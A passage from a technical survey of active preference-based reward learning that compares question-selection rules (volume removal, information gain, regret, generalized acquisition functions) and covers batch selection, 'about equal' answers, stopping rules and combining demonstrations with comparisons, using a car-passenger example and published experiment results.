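The greedy learner therefore needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For example, with 24 questions it can remove at least 90% of the volume that the best strategy removes with 10.

The theorem applies to a learner that maximises the average volume removed, whereas Sadigh's score is the smaller of the volumes that the two answers would remove. If the first answer has probability p, the average is 2p(1 − p) and the score is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Both increase as p approaches one half, so they rank questions in the same order and the theorem applies to either.

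The guarantee also assumes that people answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, that sampling introduces no error and that the search finds the best question every time. Sadigh acknowledges that one can't make strict claims about convergence without these assumptions. Even a perfect search might make little progress if comparing the feasible trajectories reveals little.

A more basic limitation is that volume can be removed without the car learning anything. Suppose all three types of passenger would give a certain answer half the time. That answer halves all three probabilities and so removes half the volume, but rescaling restores the belief the car started with. The car learns only if an answer removes more from the wrong weights than from the right ones, whereas the theorem concerns only the total removed. As Bıyık and colleagues point out, a bound on the unnormalised volume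 therefore guarantees little about how well the learner learns.

### The driving experiments

Sadigh tested the algorithm's accuracy in a driving simulator with one other car and trajectories of five time steps. The reward had five features: distance from the edges of the road, keeping to a lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road and distance from the other car. A simulated user compared trajectories according to hidden true weights, and Sadigh measured weight alignment after each answer.

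The algorithm was compared with two other versions. The non-active version chose a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief and showed the best trajectory for each. These questions are reasonable, since a person might want either trajectory, but they aren't chosen to be informative. The non-synthesis version used the same score as the full algorithm but searched only a fixed sample of questions.

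The full algorithm achieved significantly higher alignment than the non-active version (t(1999) = 122.4) and the non-synthesis version (t(1999) = 35.4). Even a small difference would be significant with 2,000 pairs of measurements, but dividing each t value by the square root of 2,000 gives the size of the average advantage, which was about 2.7 standard deviations of the paired differences over the non-active version and 0.8 over the non-synthesis version. Choosing informative questions therefore seems to have mattered more than building them from scratch.

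Sadigh also ran a version of the experiment in which the algorithms could pick any difference in features, without having to find two trajectories that would produce it. All the algorithms did better overall. Active selection still helped, but synthesis no longer had any advantage over a fixed list. There are only five feature differences to choose, so a list can cover the possibilities fairly well, and searching a list can't get stuck at a local maximum. Synthesis is useful when the questions must consist of real trajectories, because a random sample of long action sequences will probably miss most of the informative ones.

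The simulated user's reward was exactly linear in the five features, so Sadigh also ran a usability study with people. The study began with a reference belief instead of a uniform one, and each person answered 10 questions to personalise it. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate three driving styles, produced by the learned weights, a slightly altered version of them and a heavily altered version.

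People tended to prefer the driving style from the learned weights. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so, as Sadigh notes, the study doesn't show that the method can adapt to individuals. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and simulator. The study's design may have contributed too, because everyone started from the same belief and ten answers provide at most ten bits of information to update it.

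### Asking in batches

Before each question, the learner has to sample from its new belief and run the search again while the person waits. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* reports that participants in a study by Malayandi Palan and colleagues raised concerns about the speed. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduce the wait by choosing several questions at a time. Several people who share the same preferences can also answer a batch in parallel.

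The learner can't simply take the ten questions with the highest scores, because many of them will be nearly the same. It also can't check every possible batch, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions from a list of 200. Bıyık and Sadigh instead generate 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance, keep the 200 with the highest scores under the current belief and use a shortcut to choose 10 of these. They compare four shortcuts:

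- Greedy selection takes the 10 highest scores and ignores similarity.
- Medoid selection sorts the questions into 10 clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central question in each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but uses only the questions on the outer edge of the set, which are further apart.
- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the one with the lower score, until 10 remain.

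In simulations, successive elimination generally worked best and greedy selection worst. The table shows the average computing time per question for successive elimination and for Sadigh's original method. The other shortcuts took about as long as successive elimination.

| Task | One question at a time | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 s | 5.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177.4 s | 4.1 s |
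| Driving up a hill | 96.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Tossing a ball | 149.3 s | 3.9 s |

The speedup comes partly from batching and partly from searching a ready-made list instead of synthesising trajectories. If choosing a batch took as long as synthesising one question, batches of 10 would be 10 times faster, but the actual ratios range from 14 to 46. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that using a list makes the comparison uneven, but they argue that asking one question at a time would be slow even with a list, because the learner would still have to resample its belief after every answer.

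With batches of 10, the learner chooses the tenth question without knowing the answers to the previous nine. In a simple system where the actions were themselves the features, the original method learned more from each question than any of the batch methods. The guarantee is also weaker by a factor of the batch size. To remove 90% of the volume that the best strategy removes in 10 questions, a learner with batches of 10 may need about 230 questions instead of 24. This bound is pessimistic because the proof assumes that only the highest-scoring question in each batch removes any volume.

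In the landing and tossing tasks, however, the original method learned poorly even when measured per question, probably because its search got stuck on local peaks. This qualifies Sadigh's finding that synthesis works better, since choosing from a fixed list can beat synthesis if the list is long enough and the search is hard enough.

Bıyık and Sadigh also asked 10 people to answer 150 questions, chosen by successive elimination, on each of two tasks. As in Sadigh's study, most people had similar preferences about driving. There were two exceptions. One person would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. People differed more in the tossing task, where they could choose either of two baskets. Three preferred the nearer basket, and the learned weights reflected this. This is better evidence that the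 method can adapt to individuals, although there was no independent measure of what each person wanted. Judging by the resulting behaviour, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing, far more than the 10 in Sadigh's study.

### Keeping a batch diverse

The shortcuts balance a question's score against its similarity to other questions in fairly improvised ways. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, combine the two in one formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets of a list that gives low probability to subsets with similar members. To define one, the learner fills in a matrix L with an entry for every pair of questions i and j:

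L(i, j) = q(i)^γ × S(i, j) × q(j)^γ

Here q is a question's score, and S is a similarity that equals 1 for identical questions and falls towards 0 as their feature differences ψ move apart:

S(i, j) = exp(−|ψ(i) − ψ(j)|² / 2σ²)

The number γ sets how much the scores matter, and σ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions. For a batch of two with γ = 1, this is

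q(i)² q(j)² [1 − S(i, j)²]

Suppose two questions each score 0.5 and have a similarity of 0.9. Their determinant is 0.012. Replacing one of them with a question that scores only 0.4 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the determinant to 0.040, so the new batch is more than three times as probable as the first.

The similarity formula can rate "A or B?" and "B or A?" as very different questions, even though they provide the same information, because swapping the two options reverses the sign of ψ.

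Finding the most probable batch exactly is intractable for long lists, so the learner approximates it by starting with one question and repeatedly adding whichever question increases the determinant most. If the first question has the highest score, the batch guarantee still holds.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each and simulated users who never made mistakes. After 30 questions, the new method had significantly higher alignment than all four shortcuts in three of the tasks. In the simplest task, it matched successive elimination and had significantly higher alignment than the other three. They used another 100 reward functions to tune γ. The best value was 4 for reaching with a robot arm, 1 for tossing and for the simplest task, and 0 for driving, though the differences were slight.

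With γ = 0, the scores have no effect after the learner picks its 200 candidates, so in the driving task diversity alone was enough to choose among them. The guarantee doesn't cover this setting, because each question on its own has the same determinant and the learner need not start with the one that removes the most volume.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* repeats the comparison in five tasks, but scores the questions by information gain instead of volume removal. The determinantal method did best in four tasks, and successive elimination did best in the fifth, landing a spacecraft. The determinantal method also beat simulated annealing, a general search method which was given the same amount of time and tried to optimise the whole batch directly. In the driving task, the determinantal method took just over 3 seconds per question, compared with just under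 3 for the shortcuts and 36 for choosing one question at a time. For the robot arm, synthesising questions one at a time was too slow to include in the comparison.

All these experiments used a fixed batch size. The first few answers usually change the belief most, so Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later.

### Why identical options get the top score

The score has a flaw that better searches and batches can't fix. Suppose the car asks its passenger to choose between A and an exact copy of A.

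| Question | Hurried | Balanced | Cautious | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A or A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"A or B?" and "A or A?" both reach the maximum score of 0.5, although the answer to "A or B?" helps distinguish the hurried type from the cautious one and the answer to "A or A?" provides no information. "A or Mid?" scores lower than both, at 0.45, even though its answer would give the car some information.

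Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that this happens for every belief and any number of options. Suppose a question has K options, and let p(i) be the average probability, under the current belief, that the person picks option i. That answer removes a volume of 1 − p(i), so the average volume removed is

Σ p(i) [1 − p(i)] = 1 − Σ p(i)²

The probabilities p(i) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, where it is K × (1/K)² = 1/K. No question can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K of the volume on average. If all K options are identical, a person with any weights picks each one with probability 1/K, so the question reaches this limit and is a global optimum.

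The same holds for Sadigh's version of the score, which considers only the least favourable answer. That answer has the largest p(i), which is at least 1/K, so the score is also at most 1 − 1/K. Identical options are always feasible, because any trajectory the car can drive can be used for every option.

This also shows that a strategy can meet the theorem's guarantee without learning anything. A car that asks "A or A?" ten times removes 99.9% of the volume, and no other strategy with ten pairwise questions can remove more on average, but the car ends with the same belief it started with.

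Yet volume removal learned the right weights in Sadigh's simulations. Bıyık and colleagues explain that it works because its search is imperfect. The search usually stops at a local peak near where it started, and the question there is often informative, so a better search could make the method worse.

The flaw also depends on which likelihood the score uses. The proof requires the probabilities of the possible answers to add up to 1, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. The simplified likelihood that Sadigh uses to speed up sampling, min(1, exp(w·ψ)), doesn't meet this requirement. For identical options it equals 1 whatever the weights are, so the answer removes nothing and the question scores 0, while "A or B?" scores 0.29. Using the simplified likelihood in the score therefore avoids the flaw, but the guarantee applies only to the original likelihood.

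With the original likelihood, the problem also affects options that are similar but not identical. If the car shows two trajectories that differ by a slight turn of the wheel, every type of passenger is close to guessing, and the score is close to 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues give examples from the driving and tossing tasks in which volume removal chose two options that were almost equally good. Such questions are uninformative and hard to answer. The score doesn't separate them from good questions because it depends only on the average probability of each answer and not on how much the types of passenger disagree, which is the only difference between "A or B?" and "A or A?".

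## Choosing comparisons by information gain

Volume removal doesn't distinguish "A or B?" from "A or A?" because its score depends only on how well the learner can predict the answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues instead propose choosing questions by information gain, which is how much the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Their rule is now the standard baseline for new methods.

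### The car's uncertainty and the passenger's

The rule measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. After the passenger demonstrated Mid, the car's belief was 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29, which has an entropy of 1.57 bits. If the car asks "A or B?" and the passenger picks A, the belief becomes 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07, with an entropy of 1.29 bits. The answer B gives the mirror image of this belief, which has the same entropy. The question is therefore worth 0.28 bits. In general,

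gain(Q) = H(w) − average over answers q of H(w | q)

Calculating the gain this way requires a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut, because it can be written as

P(w | q) / P(w) = P(q | w) / P(q)

If we take the logarithm of both sides and average over weights and answers, the left side becomes the drop in uncertainty about the weights once the answer is known. The right side becomes the drop in uncertainty about the answer once the weights are known. The two are equal, so

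gain(Q) = H(q) − average over weights w of H(q | w)

Here H(q) is the car's uncertainty about the passenger's answer. H(q | w) is the passenger's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the passenger's weights exactly.

| Question | Car's uncertainty | Passenger's average uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
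| A or Mid | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| B or Mid | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| A or A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The car can't predict the answer to "A or A?", and knowing the person's preferences wouldn't help. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if those preferences were known, so it gives this question the lowest possible score, while volume removal gives it the highest.

With a sample of M weight vectors from the belief, the formula becomes

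gain(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ [M P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′)]

The fraction compares an answer's probability under one sampled weight vector with its average probability across the samples. If all the samples give the same answer probabilities, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the question's expected information gain is 0. The formula uses the same answer probabilities as volume removal and takes computing time of the same order.

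### Why the questions tend to be easy

In the earlier example, a car knows only that its passenger wants to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 mph. Suppose the passenger loses 1 unit of reward for every mph away from their favourite speed, and the rationality coefficient is 1. The car could ask "24.9 or 25.1?" or "22.5 or 27.5?". Both questions test whether the favourite speed is below or above 25 mph. A passenger who never made mistakes would give exactly 1 bit of information by answering either one, and volume removal scores them equally.

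When the passenger can make mistakes, the two questions yield very different amounts of information. The rewards of 24.9 and 25.1 mph differ by at most 0.2, so the passenger picks the better speed only about 55% of the time, and the answer provides 0.007 bits. With 22.5 and 27.5 mph, the rewards differ by 5 for half of all possible passengers, who almost never choose wrongly. That answer provides 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much.

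Information gain therefore favours questions that people can answer reliably, without a separate bonus for ease. In the journal version of their work, Bıyık and colleagues stress that this is "not a heuristic addition", because an unreliable answer gives the learner less information. Easy questions can still be uninformative, though. Most passengers could easily choose between merging at 25 mph and at 5 mph, but the car can already predict their choice.

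The rule also measures ease only on average over the belief. "A or B?" is the car's best question, even though a balanced passenger, the most likely type under the car's belief, would be equally likely to give either answer. The estimate of ease depends on the learner's model of the person, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model. If the car's model assumed a much higher rationality coefficient, the rule would rate "24.9 or 25.1?" as a good question.

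Easy questions may also mislead people into thinking that the robot doesn't understand something it has learned, a finding that Bıyık and colleagues cite from Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021).

### Letting people answer "about equal"

A balanced passenger has no good way to answer "A or B?" when the only options are A and B. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add the answer "about equal", using a model of choice from Krishnan (1977). The model has a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

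P(ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

P(ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(ξ₁) × P(ξ₂)

The three probabilities add up to 1. At δ = 0 the third is zero, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Bıyık and colleagues use δ = 1, which gives these probabilities for "A or B?":

| Passenger | Belief before | A | About equal | B | Belief after "about equal" |
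|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Cautious | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

If the only possible answers to "A or B?" were A and B, neither would change the probability of the balanced type. The answer "about equal" raises that probability from 0.41 to 0.59, and allowing it increases the question's information gain from 0.28 to 0.35 bits.

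The extra answer also helps volume removal. At δ = 1, a question with two identical options removes 0.64 of the volume on average and "A or B?" removes 0.67, so the useless question no longer ranks highest. But if δ is about 0.69, people shown two identical trajectories give each of the three answers a third of the time, and the useless question again gets the highest possible score.

In simulations, the "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. To test whether the option helps only by preventing wrong answers, Bıyık and colleagues ran a version that discarded every "about equal" answer. In three of the four tasks, it learned more slowly than a version that used them, so these answers are informative. The learner doesn't need to know δ in advance. When simulated people had different values of δ between 0 and 2 and the learner had to infer them, it still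 did better than with only two possible answers, though not as well as when it knew δ.

### When to stop asking

Each question takes up the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues give every question a cost c(Q), measured in the same units as information, and have the learner choose the question with the largest net value:

gain(Q) − c(Q)

The learner stops asking questions when the best remaining question has a negative net value. Suppose a question's net value is its expected information gain minus 0.2 bits. The car asks "A or B?", which has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. If the passenger picks A, the best remaining question is the same one again, but its expected gain is now 0.19 bits, so the car stops.

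Bıyık and colleagues prove that the best time to stop is when no single question is worth its cost. Several answers together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone, because later answers partly repeat earlier ones, so no list of questions would be worth its total cost either.

However, the proof assumes that the learner fixes its list of questions in advance, whereas a real learner can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the passenger is hurried and gives the other two types 5% each, the passenger never makes mistakes, and each question costs 0.47 bits. The best question, "A or Mid?", yields an expected 0.469 bits, which is less than its cost, so a car following the rule stops. It would do better to ask. Nine times out of ten the passenger picks A, and the car can stop. Otherwise the passenger is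 equally likely to be balanced or cautious, and asking "B or Mid?" yields a full bit. On average, this plan gains 0.05 bits more than it costs, so a learner following the rule can stop slightly too early.

In simulations, the stopping rule came close to the best achievable total of information minus cost. The main test used a cost that was lower for questions whose trajectories differ mostly in one feature, since such questions may be easier to interpret. A constant cost gave similar results. Bıyık and colleagues first had to tune both costs on 100 simulated people so that questioning would end roughly when learning levelled off. For real users, a designer has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time.

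### The missing guarantee

The last example also shows why information gain lacks the guarantee that volume removal has. Information gain isn't adaptive submodular, because a question can become more valuable as answers come in. "B or Mid?" was worth 0.29 bits before the passenger's surprising answer and 1 bit afterwards.

*Asking Easy Questions* claimed a similar guarantee, but its argument relied on ordinary submodularity, which is enough only if the learner chooses all its questions before seeing any answers. The later journal paper acknowledges the problem and no longer claims the guarantee.

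Losing the guarantee for volume removal may not matter much in practice, since it also covers strategies that learn nothing. A bound on how badly the learner ends up behaving would be more useful. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides such a bound for a learner that actively requests demonstrations, choosing them by how much information they give about its regret, the reward it loses by not behaving optimally.

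### Tests against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: controlling a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching for a goal with the arm of a Fetch robot. They generated 500,000 random questions for each task and searched the whole list under both rules. Across 100 random reward functions, choosing questions by information gain took fewer questions to reach a given weight alignment in every task, with or without the "about equal" option.

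Volume removal relies on an imperfect search to avoid nearly identical options, so searching a long list thoroughly puts it at a disadvantage. Bıyık and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in three of the tasks with trajectories generated from scratch, and learning was again faster with information gain.

The simulated people also made fewer mistakes on the information-gain questions, especially early on. But Bıyık and colleagues report in the original paper that these questions were only slightly easier than random ones, so much of the difference in ease comes from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions.

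The user studies involved 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one.

| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, rated from 1 to 7 | Information gain better | Information gain better | Information gain better |
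| Number of pairs that people couldn't tell apart | Information gain better | Information gain better | No significant difference reported |
| Preference between the two final behaviours | Information gain better | Information gain better | Not tested |

All the advantages in the table are statistically significant. The final preferences matter most because they don't depend on a simulated person with known weights. Participants watched the best trajectory for each learned reward and said which better matched their preferences. This test wasn't run on the Fetch robot because planning the trajectories would have taken too long. The studies were small, and they compared information gain only with volume removal, so they provide no evidence about whether people would notice an improvement over random questions.

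### Better beliefs and better candidates

The usefulness of information gain depends on the learner's current belief. If the learner is confident about something false, comparisons that would test it have low expected information gain, so the learner is unlikely to choose them. This can happen when a person's demonstrations neglect a feature, for instance because the person was concentrating on keeping a cup upright and paid little attention to how close it came to someone.

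In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the sampled formula but change the belief. Their robot detects which features the demonstrations neglected and discards what it had inferred about their weights. It also pushes the weights of features that seem irrelevant to the task towards zero. Its uncertainty is then greatest about the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them. In simulations with a robot arm, the reward of the learned behaviour was on average 13% higher than with the standard method after five questions, and 31% higher in the best case.

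The robot can also say which feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected belief and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told the system which features had been neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could detect them. In simulations with a single neglected feature, learning with explanations peaked early and then got worse. The answers covered only that feature, not how to balance it against the others.

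Other work improves the candidate questions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) designs both the trajectories and the environment in which they are compared. In tests with 10 simulated users, its questions had higher information gain than the baselines' for the first 10 rounds, and the method reached the true reward within 15 rounds.

### When different weights give the same behaviour

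Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even one that wouldn't change what the machine does. Suppose the car has narrowed its passenger's weights down to (0.8, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.8). Mid is the best trajectory in both cases. A car that chooses questions by information gain would still ask "A or B?", for a gain of 0.03 bits, although neither answer could change how it drives.

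Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) argue in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* that the weights are the wrong target for learning, because many different weights lead to almost the same behaviour. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting behaviour fell into a few clusters.

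An earlier method of theirs grouped weights that share a best trajectory and tried to eliminate as many groups as possible. It could be slow, since in some cases every available question affects only a few groups. Their new rule considers how costly a mistake would be. For two candidate weight vectors w_P and w_Q, with best trajectories P and Q, the regret of P under w_Q is

r(P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q

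where cost works like reward with the sign reversed. The learner shows the pair of trajectories with the highest value of

P(w_P) × P(w_Q) × [r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P)]

The question therefore offers two behaviours that are each likely to be right, but where picking the wrong one would cause high regret. If we measure regret as lost reward in the car example, the hurried and cautious types each lose 2 units when the car mistakes one for the other. Multiplying these losses by the types' probabilities gives "A or B?" a score of 0.35, compared with 0.13 for "A or Mid?". Here the rule and information gain favour the same question. But for the passenger with weights (0.8, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.8), the regret is zero, so the car has no reason to ask anything.

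Wilde and colleagues compared the rules over 10 questions, with 200 simulated users per task. The driving task had four features, and an extended version added features such as acceleration and minimum speed. In the third task, a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights, including one for each of 18 areas to seek out or avoid.

| Task | Error in behaviour with information gain | Error in behaviour with regret | Correct answers (information gain / regret) |
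|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Slightly lower at the end | Lower from questions 2 to 8 | 84% / 94% |
| Extended driving | Median about 0.05 after 10 questions | Median close to 0 after 8 questions | 92% / 96% |
| Mobile robot | Mean about 0.15 after 8 questions | Close to 0 in nearly all runs after 5 questions | 99% / 99% |

In the basic driving task, choosing questions by information gain gave more accurate weights, but the two rules produced about equally good behaviour overall. In the two larger tasks, neither rule recovered the weights well, but regret produced much better behaviour. This was despite the regret learner assuming that users are right 85% of the time no matter how similar the options are, while the simulated users followed the Boltzmann-rational model. Regret questions were also easier to answer in the driving tasks, because options with high regret differ a lot in cost.

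In the driving tasks, the regret rule selected from trajectories that were each optimal for some weights, while the information gain rule selected from 500,000 random pairs. This could have favoured the regret rule, but Wilde and colleagues report that using the optimal trajectories with the information gain rule made no difference.

A stronger reason for caution is that the behaviour came from the same situation in which the learner asked its questions. Two weight vectors that produce the same behaviour there may produce different behaviour elsewhere. Wilde and colleagues tested this by moving the other car to five new starting positions. Error in behaviour in the original situation correlated strongly with the error in the new ones (0.92), while error in the weights correlated only weakly (0.28). The figures for extended driving were 0.80 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, neither error predicted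 performance on new routes, because each route reveals only the weights of the areas near it. Targeting behaviour therefore seems reasonable when new situations resemble the old one, but may fail when they involve features not tested there.

Regret also takes a lot of computation, because the learner needs the best trajectory for every candidate weight vector. *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (Wilde, 2020) shows that finding the maximum regret exactly is computationally hard even with a simple planner. Wilde and colleagues avoid this by preparing a sample of 200 weight vectors for the driving tasks. They did not test the rule with people.

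### Choosing what the learner should get right

The developers of the information gain method have largely accepted the objection. Bıyık and colleagues say in their description of the *APReL* software library that regret-based questions use data more efficiently when the goal is to find the best trajectory rather than the reward function. Bıyık also co-authored a more general answer to the objection.

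Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose a measure f(w, w′) of how well two reward functions agree in the ways that matter. Ideally, the learner would ask whatever brings its reward closest to the true one by this measure. Since it doesn't know the true reward, it treats each candidate in its belief as if it might be the true one. The best question is then the one after which two rewards drawn at random from the belief should agree most:

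score(Q) = Σ_q { E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)] }

Both averages are over the current belief, so the learner can use one sample of weights to score every candidate question.

For example, let f be 1 if two passengers have the same favourite trajectory and 0 otherwise. Under the car's current belief, two random draws agree 34% of the time. "A or B?" would raise this to 44% on average and "A or Mid?" to 38%, so the car asks "A or B?". The rule doesn't need a planner if the designer picks a measure that doesn't involve optimal trajectories. Ellis and colleagues tested three such measures:

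- Log-likelihood measures whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons.
- EPIC distance compares rewards after removing differences, such as potential shaping, that don't affect the best policy.
- The ρ-projection compares the probabilities that two rewards assign to a set of trajectories under the Boltzmann-rational model.

The designer can take the comparisons or trajectories for these measures from the setting where the machine will eventually work. This matters when questions are easier to ask in a different setting. In one experiment, the learner asked about the movements of one model of robot arm feeding a patient, then used the learned reward on a different model. In another, it learned about writing quality from comments in a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied what it had learned to a philosophy forum. A third experiment used artificial data whose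 features had different distributions in the two settings.

All the variants outperformed information gain in the new setting on the measures Ellis and colleagues used, by up to 85%. The variant designed for a given measure usually did best on it, but in the Reddit experiment the log-likelihood variant eventually beat the ρ-projection variant on the ρ-projection measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing questions one at a time may explain this exception.

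The experiment gave the new rule two advantages. The rule optimised measures similar to those used to score the results, and it used data from the new setting, which information gain does not. The results are good evidence that a learner should use such data when it is available, but weaker evidence that choosing by information gain works poorly when the setting stays the same. All the answers came from simulated people, and about 95% of the answers agreed with the true reward.

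Information gain is the special case of the general rule in which f is the logarithm of the updated belief. The general rule has a guarantee like that of volume removal if the objective is adaptive submodular, but the commonly used objectives are not.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) adapts the idea to assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The learner can't calculate a trajectory's features in advance, because the same control setting affects different bodies differently. A question that looks informative may therefore compare outcomes the device can't produce for a particular user.

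Their learner therefore models both the user's body and the user's preferences. It selects a set of settings it might ask about later, close to the point where it can't predict which outcome the user would prefer. It then tries the setting that should most reduce the average information still to be gained from that set. In simulations with 30 users, the learner needed significantly fewer questions to learn preferences with this rule than with information gain, and its model of the user's body was no less accurate. Each question still requires the user to try a new setting. At the two minutes per question that Park and Collins assume, 200 questions would take nearly seven hours.

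## Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Every rule for choosing comparisons depends on the learner's current belief. If that belief is uniform, the learner spends its early questions finding roughly the right region of the weight space, because each answer provides at most one bit. To find that region faster, DemPref, the method in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), computes a starting belief from one or more demonstrations and then refines it with actively chosen comparisons. In the car example, the passenger likewise drove Mid first and then answered "A or B?".

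### The starting belief

For demonstrations ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, DemPref starts from

b(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D w · [Φ(ξ₁) + Φ(ξ₂) + …])

Here P(w) is the prior, usually uniform over weights of length at most 1, and β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The learner then updates this belief after each answer to a comparison, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Palan and colleagues chose the comparisons by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues later replaced this with information gain and added the rule for when to stop asking. In most of their experiments, they set β_D to 0.02 and the coefficient for comparisons to 1, so the learner treated demonstrations as much noisier evidence.

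The formula leaves out Z(w), the sum over all feasible trajectories that makes maximum-entropy IRL computationally demanding. Omitting it makes the belief easy to sample, but also makes the belief depend on where each feature's zero lies. Suppose all three of the car's trajectories were 10 units faster, so that B, the slowest, became (10, 2). B would still be the trajectory a cautious passenger is most likely to drive, and with Z(w) the cautious type would still get a probability of 0.62. Without Z(w), and with β_D = 1, the hurried type gets 0.83, only because B's speed is now high in absolute terms. A designer can avoid this particular error by measuring each feature relative to a typical trajectory.

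### How many questions a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks. A planner produced the demonstrations by optimising the true reward, and a simulated person then answered comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons the learner needed, with and without a demonstration, to reach the same weight alignment.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
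|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 questions. (The description of the experiment mentions only 25 questions per run, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.)

But a comparison can be more informative than a demonstration. In the car example, with β = 1 for both and all three types equally likely, a demonstration gives 0.24 bits on average and "A or B?" gives 0.32. The passenger who takes the wheel may drive Mid, which reveals little, whereas the question doesn't offer Mid as an option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyses a simplified model with this structure. If there is only one direction of reward to learn and the demonstrator has at least one compromise available, a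 comparison between the extremes always gives more information than a demonstration. With more directions to learn, a comparison may test one that doesn't matter to the person, and which source is more informative can depend on how reliably people choose.

Palan and colleagues found that a single demonstration reliably improved results in all three tasks, but extra demonstrations had mixed effects. Three were better than one for landing the spacecraft, while for driving they helped only during the first 10 questions. On the robot arm, three did worse than one, although still better than none. They explain that good demonstrations are much harder to produce for the arm. The formula adds up the features of all the demonstrations, so several mediocre ones make the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

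### Whether demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem about the order. If the learner chooses comparisons by information gain, collecting the demonstrations first should give at least as much information in total as collecting them afterwards. The proof splits the total into two parts:

total information = information from the demonstrations + information the answers add to it

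The demonstrations alone provide the same information whether they come before or after the comparisons, because the learner doesn't influence them. A learner that has already seen the demonstrations picks the comparison questions that add the most to that information. According to this argument, questions chosen without seeing the demonstrations can't add more, so collecting demonstrations first is never worse.

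This follows directly when the learner asks only one question, because it picks the question with the highest information gain under its belief after the demonstrations. The order may still make no difference. In the car example, "A or B?" is the best question whether or not the passenger has driven first.

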